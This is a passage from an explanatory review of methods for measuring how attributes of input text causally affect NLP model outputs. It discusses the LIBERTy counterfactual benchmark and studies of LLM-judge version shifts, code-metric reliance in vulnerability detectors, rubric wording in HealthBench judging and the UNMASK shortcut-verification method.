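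A *structural counterfactual* is the text that the same process would have produced if one attribute had been different. Generating one means keeping the original's noise terms, persona and template, setting the chosen attribute to its new value, recalculating everything that depends on that attribute, and then having GPT-4o write the text again.

For example, a White woman aged 33 to 44 whose noise term for education is 0.1 has an education value of 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 = 1.3, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. If we change her gender, the value becomes 1.7, which rounds to a master's. The counterfactual applicant is therefore a man with a higher degree, so the comparison measures the total effect of gender, whereas swapping the name on a CV would measure only a direct effect.

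GPT-4o writes at temperature 0 so that random word choices don't add differences between the two texts. Toker and colleagues call the resulting effects exact, which is true for this process, including GPT-4o's writing habits. In one printed pair, an applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium, but the new statement also adds mentions of leading teams and increasing client engagement. The benchmark counts any rise in the rating from these additions as an effect of socioeconomic background.

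There are three datasets, with texts of 311 to 351 words on average.

| Dataset | Type of text | What the model predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the candidate, at three levels | 998 |

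Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They found that 94.2% of the intended attribute values were stated or implied, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. They rated how plausible each pair was as an original and its counterfactual, giving an average of 4.44 out of 5.

### How the methods ranked

The benchmark covers five models. Toker and colleagues trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on 1,500 generated texts per dataset, and prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without training them. They did not test CONEXP or S-Learner. Five of the eight methods they did test are forms of matching, each of which averages over three matched texts:

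- Task-trained matching compares texts using the internal activity of a DeBERTa model trained on the same prediction task.
- Two methods match on predicted attributes. One requires the labels to agree and allows a single mismatch if necessary, while the other compares the predicted probabilities of every label.
- Two methods use general-purpose measures of text similarity, one from a sentence-embedding model and one from an untrained-for-the-task DeBERTa.

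The remaining methods are ConceptSHAP, edits written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and LEACE, which erases an attribute from a model's internal activity as INLP does. The error in the table is the mean of the three distances. The next column shows how often a method correctly identified which of two changes would have the larger effect on a given text, and the last shows how often it correctly identified which of two attributes would have the larger average effect.

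| Method | Error | Correct order, individual effects | Correct order, average effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained matching | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Matching on label probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching on labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching on sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching on general DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
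| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP (trained models only) | not tested | not tested | 0.41 |

Task-trained matching has an advantage when the model under study is also a DeBERTa trained on the same task. Its error in that case was 0.16, less than half that of the next best method. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for matching on label probabilities. Results for other large commercial models are likely to be closer to those for GPT-4o.

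Edits by a language model ranked best on CEBaB but nearly last on this benchmark. Toker and colleagues suggest that methods score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, whereas their own benchmark requires methods to follow the process that generated the data. For example, an editor who changes an applicant's gender cannot know that, under the benchmark's equations, the applicant would also have a master's degree.

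This cannot be the whole explanation. Matching on labels also keeps education the same when gender changes, and it did better than Gemini. Gemini's edits also had their highest error, 0.67, on the disease data, where five of the seven symptoms have no effect on any other symptom, so changing one of those five alone is correct. Gemini may have expressed mild and strong symptoms differently from GPT-4o, or some of its edits may have failed. The annotators checked GPT-4o's texts, so their checks don't rule out failed edits by Gemini.

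The instructions to Gemini made little difference. In a smaller test on the CV data, four prompts that differed in what else they let Gemini change gave errors between 0.54 and 0.59.

### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

The same pairs show how much each model responds to demographic attributes. For each pair, Toker and colleagues sum the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three outcomes, which gives a score from 0 to 2. They then average the scores over all changes to an attribute. The last row of the table shows the effect on the outcome in the equations themselves.

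| | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Equations | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

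Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama and GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic attributes, probably because their developers trained them to be. The figures only partly support this. GPT-4o had the highest score of any model for race in the violence data. Llama scored between 0.21 and 0.23 there for all seven attributes, including department and seniority, so its low sensitivity was not specific to demographics. Neither model was trained on the invented data, so there is also no reason to expect them to reproduce its effects.

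A high score is not evidence of racial bias either. In the equations, changing a nurse's race can also change her department, and GPT-4o's score for department was 1.20. The prompts also encouraged GPT-4o to use demographics. The CV prompt asked for a judgement based on both professional and demographic information, and the violence prompt listed race, gender and age among the known risk factors.

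The scores also ignore the direction of each change and have no paraphrase baseline. The two texts in a pair differ in wording throughout, so every score may partly reflect sensitivity to wording. We would expect Llama's nearly identical scores on the violence data if rewording accounted for most of its response.

### Individual and average effects

A method can predict average effects well but individual effects poorly. Suppose that making the food negative lowers the ratings of half of all reviews by two stars and doesn't change the rest. The average effect is −1. Without confounding, the naive difference would also be −1, which is right as an average but wrong by one star for every review. CEBaB would score it on its errors for individual reviews. Abraham and colleagues chose individual effects because they wanted to explain why a model gave a particular output, and they did not score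 any method on average effects.

LIBERTy scores methods on both individual and average effects, and the best method can differ between the two. For GPT-4o on the CV data, Gemini's edits had the lowest error for individual effects (0.43), although they did badly overall. Task-trained matching was best at ordering individual effects but worst at ordering the average effects of the eight attributes. It ordered 18 of the 28 pairs of attributes correctly, while the other methods got 21 or 22. With so few pairs, the gap could be due to chance.

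The average effects matter more to someone who wants to know which attributes drive a model's ratings in general. Neither benchmark tests how closely the naive difference or a regression matches them. Reber and colleagues' tests of RATE compared the naive difference with average effects, but the true answers in those tests were known only approximately.

LIBERTy could fill this gap with little extra work, since its average effects are already available, but the result would still depend on its equations. Toker and colleagues point out that these equations need not match the real world, because the aim is to explain the model's behaviour on whatever texts it receives. This is a good defence of the measured effects, but it does not apply to the error of a correlation-based method, which depends on how strongly attributes are correlated in the data. A method that did well on these generated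 CVs could therefore do badly on real ones, where the attributes have different associations and some relevant attributes are unlabelled.

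## Predictors found in natural inputs and then tested by intervention

Researchers who generate their own texts decide how to combine the attributes. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 instead started with existing material: research proposals, program code, grading rubrics and pairs of sentences. In each, researchers found something that predicted a model's output, then edited the inputs to see how the output changed. A predictor is also a *lever* if changing it changes the output.

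Some purposes only require a predictor. A company that replaces one LLM judge with another may want to know which texts to rate again, and any reliable predictor of disagreement between the judges will help. But to remove the disagreement, the company needs to find something that reduces it when changed.

### Length and the disagreement between two judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied what happens when a research pipeline switches to a newer version of its judge. The judges scored machine learning proposals derived from conference submissions. For each proposal, the *version gap* is the old judge's score minus the new judge's, in standard deviations (SD), so a positive gap means the new judge is stricter.

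The average gap between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 was only 0.11 SD, and its confidence interval included zero. But this average combined larger gaps in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 SD on the third they had rated highest. The gaps for individual proposals had a reliability of 0.81 across two rounds of scoring. For the Qwen and Mistral judges in the study, the reliability was 0.25 and 0.33, which left little stable disagreement to explain.

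Zhang and Yang regressed the Gemma gap on each proposal's year, subfield, reviewer scores, number of known flaws and length, and on whether the model recognised the original paper. Together these features explained 46% of the variation. Of the features they single out, length had the largest t-statistic (−3.7), and Gemma 4 rated longer proposals relatively more favourably. They also describe style as one of the strongest correlates, although their listed features don't include a measure of it.

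All the features together explain 46% of the variation. With about 200 proposals, a t-statistic of 3.7 means that length explains only about 6% or 7% of the variation that the other features leave unexplained. Length was therefore a much weaker predictor than the 46% suggests, even before any editing.

The intervention used the 24 proposals whose gaps were furthest from the average. A language model prepared two edited versions of each. One cut the text to a median of 69% of its original length but kept the technical claims and numbers. The other kept the length but removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis. Both Gemma judges then scored each edited and unedited version three times.

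| Edit | Change in the size of the gap | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter text | +0.02 SD | −0.15 to +0.21 |
| Neutral style | +0.04 SD | −0.06 to +0.15 |

Neither edit had a detectable effect on the size of the gap, and the intervals exclude average changes of more than about 0.2 SD. Zhang and Yang conclude that the judges respond differently to some aspect of the content that neither edit removes. For instance, longer proposals might describe their experiments more fully, and Gemma 4 might give more credit for that. Length would then predict the gap, but cutting words while keeping the experiments would not change it.

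The unedited versions were an essential control because the researchers had picked proposals with extreme gaps. A gap can be extreme partly by chance, and it will then tend to be smaller when the judges score the proposal again. With a reliability of 0.81, a group of proposals averaging 1.5 SD from the mean gap would average about 1.2 SD on a second scoring. Comparing the edited texts with the original scores could therefore have shown a fall of 0.3 SD even if editing had no effect. Comparing them with unedited texts scored at the same time avoids this problem. The new gaps for the unedited texts correlated at 0.93 with the original ones, so the judges disagreed about the same proposals in the same way.

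Even with the control, the 24 proposals are not typical. Their extreme gaps may come from serious flaws or unusual strengths that outweigh any effect of length, so shortening an ordinary proposal might change its rating more.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured only the size of the gap. Like flip rates and JSD, this measure can hide a consistent shift in one direction. The regression predicts that shortening a proposal will make Gemma 4 relatively harsher and so raise the gap. If both gaps rose by 0.3 SD, a gap of +1.5 would become +1.8 and a gap of −1.5 would become −1.2, and their average size would still be 1.5. The 24 proposals probably include gaps in both directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that length and style do not explain why these gaps are so large, but weaker evidence that length has no effect on the gap.

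The study also tested whether recognising a paper affected the version gap, with less decisive results. Qwen 3.6 could identify the original papers for 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5, and the gap was 0.155 SD larger for recognised proposals. These proposals were also older and had higher reviewer scores, so recognition might not be the cause. Rewriting the titles cut recognition from 29% to 3%. The estimated effect on the gap was 0.095 SD, in the direction the correlation suggested, but the interval included zero, and the experiment was too small to tell whether recognition affects the gap.

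### Code metrics and real patches

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) looked for predictors of a different kind of rating, a model's estimate of whether code has a security flaw, in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*. They used 23 simple metrics, such as the number of local variables, the depth of nested loops and the size of the syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure. A classifier given only these metrics did about as well as the best of five language models trained for the task. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lowered by both missed flaws and false alarms, was 20.3, compared with 20.7 for the best model and 4.4 for random guessing.

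The models could reach similar accuracy using different information, so the researchers looked for more direct evidence. They could recover many of the metrics from the models' internal activity. A linear equation explained 91% of the variation in syntax tree size with UniXcoder, 86% with PDBERT and 80% with CodeGen 2.5. All five models' predictions also correlated with the metrics, more strongly for metrics that were easier to recover. Adding the metrics to the models' own information changed the F1 score by less than 0.14 points on average, so the metrics contributed almost nothing new.

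To go beyond correlation, Weissberg and colleagues used real changes to the code. They retrieved the versions of each function before and after nearby commits (saved changes in a project's history) and recorded how the metrics and the model's prediction changed. A linear regression then predicted the change in prediction, $\Delta y$, from the changes in all 23 metrics. If $\Delta s$ is the regression's prediction, the share of variation explained is

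$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\Delta y - \Delta s)^2}{\sum(\Delta y - \overline{\Delta y})^2}.$$

| Model | Parameters | F1 score | Variation in prediction changes explained by metric changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.7 | 42% |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.5 | 38% |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.5 | 25% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | 18.6 | About 0 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | 17.1 | About 0 |

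For the three smaller models, Weissberg and colleagues call this a causal dependency on the metrics. The evidence is stronger than a correlation across different functions, because comparing two versions of one function holds constant whatever the patch leaves unchanged, such as the project's coding conventions. Other changes in the patch could still influence the result.

Suppose a patch fixes a vulnerability by adding an "if" statement that checks whether a number is within bounds before the code uses it. The added statement also changes several metrics. A model that detected the vulnerability would lower its estimate after the patch, but the regression would attribute the drop to the extra "if" statement.

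The resulting error can be large. Suppose that out of 100 patches, 50 fix a flaw by adding an "if" statement, 20 add one for an unrelated reason, and 30 add none. A perfect detector lowers its estimate by the same amount for each of the 50 fixes and leaves the others unchanged. The number of added "if" statements would then explain 43% of the variation in its estimates, about the same as the metrics explained for UniXcoder, even though the detector does not use that number.

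This confounder is probably less common in the real data. Only 6,062 of the dataset's 224,533 functions have a known vulnerability, so most of the patches probably do not fix one. But an ordinary patch, like the bundled edits in the earlier discussion of wording, still changes many things at once. It may add function calls, rename variables or change how the program handles errors, and a model might respond to any of these. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden variable affecting both the metrics and the predictions would lead them to overestimate the role of the metrics. They chose real patches because artificial edits might produce code unlike anything the models had learnt from.

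The $R^2$ also combines all 23 metrics, so it does not measure the effect of any one of them. Testing the effect of the number of local variables would require something closer to a controlled edit, such as adding unused variables. This would leave the vulnerability unchanged but make the code look less natural.

The near-zero results for the larger models are easier to interpret, but not conclusive. CodeGen 2.5's internal activity encoded the size of the syntax tree and its predictions correlated with the metrics, yet changes in the metrics explained almost none of the changes in its predictions. A model can therefore encode an attribute that correlates with its output without that attribute explaining how the output changes. However, $R^2$ measures a share of the variation, so a model that responded to the metrics exactly as UniXcoder does, but also responded strongly to variable names,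 would have a lower $R^2$. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the larger models rely on other simple features outside the study's list, because a deeper understanding of the code should have led to better detection.

All five are specialised models that predate the current generation, so the results say little about how newer general-purpose models find vulnerabilities.

### Rubric wording and verdicts

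A judge's ratings can also correlate with the instructions it receives. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) studied HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians wrote specific criteria for answers to each medical conversation. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether answers from four models met each criterion. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the verdict from the criterion's text alone.

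The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on failures, ranged from 0.80 to 0.88 depending on which model wrote the answers. Always guessing the more common verdict would give 0.50. Criteria that led to failures tended to be longer and to contain words such as "fail" and "should". Similar classifiers also did better than chance on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark about research questions.

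A perfect judge could produce the same result, so it does not establish that this judge bases its decisions on the criterion's wording. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, an answer is more likely to recommend seeing a doctor than to give the correct starting dose of a second-line drug, and anyone can guess from the two criteria alone which one more answers will fail.

Bagaria and colleagues recognised that differences in difficulty could explain the association, so they ran two experiments. In the first, Mistral-7B wrote pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other meant to violate it. The judge assessed both answers in each pair, which gave 493 usable pairs.

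| | Violating answer passed | Violating answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying answer passed | 107 | 186 |
| Satisfying answer failed | 88 | 112 |

The judge passed the satisfying answer and failed the violating one in only 186 cases, or 37.7%. In another 88, it did the reverse. Overall, it passed 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones, so the content of the answer moved the pass rate by 20 percentage points.

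The judge did poorly, but this does not show that the criterion's wording determined its verdicts. If the wording largely determined them, the two answers in a pair would usually receive the same verdict. They did in only 219 of the 493 pairs, whereas unrelated verdicts with these pass rates would agree in about 237. This comparison is not conclusive, because the pairs in which the judge clearly recognised the contrast lower the number of agreements. Still, the figures suggest inconsistent judging more than reliance on the rubric's wording.

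Some of the inconsistency may also come from the set-up. Mistral-7B is a small model and may not always have satisfied a clinician's criterion, although the researchers inspected the answers. They report using a temperature of 1 for all model queries. Without repeated queries, we can't tell how much of the 62.3% failure rate is random variation.

In the second experiment, Mistral-7B rewrote the criterion to reverse its meaning, and the answer stayed the same. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In nearly all the other cases, the judge failed the answer under both versions of the criterion. This is sometimes correct. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both a criterion that asks for the correct dose and one that asks for an incorrect dose.

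The classifier showed that the wording of a criterion predicts the verdict, but neither experiment changed the wording alone. Bagaria and colleagues changed the answer in one experiment and the meaning of the criterion in the other. Both experiments raise doubts about the judge, but they don't show whether the wording itself affects the verdict. To test that, an experimenter could reword a criterion without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "should not fail to mention the dose" with "mentions the dose", and have the judge assess the same answer again.

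### Finding and verifying shortcuts

The studies above began with features the researchers had chosen, or with a single classifier. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for predictors and the test of whether a model depends on them. Its main example is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Models often learn shortcuts for this task, such as predicting contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "not".

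GPT-4o first reads batches of unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns that might correlate with a label. It writes each pattern as short code that returns true or false for any input, such as a check for whether the sentences share more than two words. Other steps correct faulty code and remove duplicates. A statistical test then keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. Ravuru and Srivastava reduced 625 initial proposals to 172 distinct patterns and selected 10 for further testing.

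The next step tests whether the model's predictions are also associated with the pattern, using examples that contain the pattern but don't have its usual label. A pattern passes if the model predicts the usual label more often for these examples than for examples without the pattern. All 10 patterns passed for both models in the study, BERT and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative. The evidence so far comes entirely from unaltered texts.

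For the intervention, GPT-4o edits each example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model labels the edited example without access to the original label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A pattern counts as verified if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

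Nine of the 10 patterns passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table lists seven of them. The *odds ratio* is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in BERT's probability | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| More than half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 points | Both |
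| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 points | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "always" or "never" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

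Patterns more strongly associated with the label did not tend to have larger effects on BERT's predictions. Across all 10 patterns, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and the drop in BERT's probability is −0.30. Ten patterns are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the only unverified pattern has the highest odds ratio, so anyone using odds ratios to decide what to fix would have started with it.

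That pattern may still affect BERT's predictions. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the verified patterns. But the pattern is rare, so the test had only 27 pairs of texts and about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. The results for RoBERTa are better evidence that a predictor can fail an intervention test. For the three patterns verified only on BERT, the same edits changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than the 3-point threshold.

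The verified effects may be overestimates, for two reasons. When several patterns occur in one example, GPT-4o removes them together, so the drop measured for one pattern may include the effects of the others. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the drops as upper bounds. The edits may also change the meaning. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edited texts kept their label, but only 45 of the 50 inference examples did. In some of the failures, the edit had softened the claim, for example from "never" to "rarely". Even a model that uses no shortcuts should become less confident in a contradiction after such an edit. If its probability of contradiction fell by 80 points on one edit in ten, the average drop would be 8 points, as large as several in the table. The reviewer considered the five failures borderline, so the real error is probably smaller.

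The procedure also has no paraphrase baseline, which matters because it edits examples from the models' training data. A model may be unusually confident on a sentence it was trained on and less confident after any rewording. The RoBERTa results are somewhat reassuring, since rewording alone did not reliably lower its predictions.

A further test on film reviews found patterns such as "worst" and "terrible" in negative reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. Across two datasets, 13 patterns had enough examples to test, and none passed. Removing them changed BERT's probability by less than 1 point on average. A reviewer who calls a film the worst of the year usually gives other reasons for disliking it, and these remain after the edit.

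In a dataset of online comments, by contrast, all 10 patterns passed on both models. They included mentions of race and religion, and removing them lowered the predicted probability that a comment was toxic by 24 to 67 percentage points on BERT. When each edit removed only one pattern, nine of the 10 still passed on BERT.

Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the models to rely less on the patterns. On a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. Correcting for the unverified patterns in film reviews brought no such benefit. On one dataset, accuracy went from 92.1% to 91.9% with their main method. They also ran the search on RewardBench 2 and found, for example, that answers of more than 300 words were more often rejected in one category. This is a pattern in the benchmark's preference labels, and because they did not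 test a reward model, it does not show whether any model has a length bias.

### Why a good predictor may not be a lever

In the film reviews, and perhaps in the Gemma comparison, the predictor was a proxy for something the edit preserved. A predictor can also reflect how the dataset was built. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a labelled test set for judges in which a rule based only on length reproduces the labels better than the judge does. The labels came from the instructions used to generate the texts, and those instructions also affected length, so the rule's success does not show that length affects any judge.

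Predictors can also be redundant. Weissberg and colleagues found that a classifier using only the number of local variables reached over 90% of the F1 score of one using all 23 metrics, yet leaving out any single metric barely affected the classifier. Suppose a model flags a function if it has either many variables or deeply nested loops, and long functions usually have both. Changing only one of them would then have no effect, as with the earlier judge that gave a point only when party A's label and a conciliatory tone appeared together. Removing several patterns at once, as Ravuru and Srivastava do, can detect this dependence but doesn't show how much each pattern contributes.

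Sometimes an edit seems to have no effect because the judge is insensitive. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the quality it is supposed to assess, and should change when an edit alters that quality. A judge that always gives the same score meets the first condition but not the second. Mistral-Small 3.2, one of Zhang and Yang's judges, gave 93% of proposals the same score, so almost any edit would have seemed to have no effect. Gemma 4 was much more responsive. It scored sound proposals 3.9 SD above flawed ones on a set of test cases, so general insensitivity is unlikely to explain why shortening the proposals made so little difference.

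A predictor that doesn't itself affect ratings is useful only while the associations behind it last. If Gemma 4 rates longer proposals higher because they usually contain more detail, a conference that changes judges can use length to help decide which proposals people should check. But if applicants hear that longer proposals do better and start padding theirs, the padding won't raise their scores, and length will stop predicting scores because it will no longer indicate detail.
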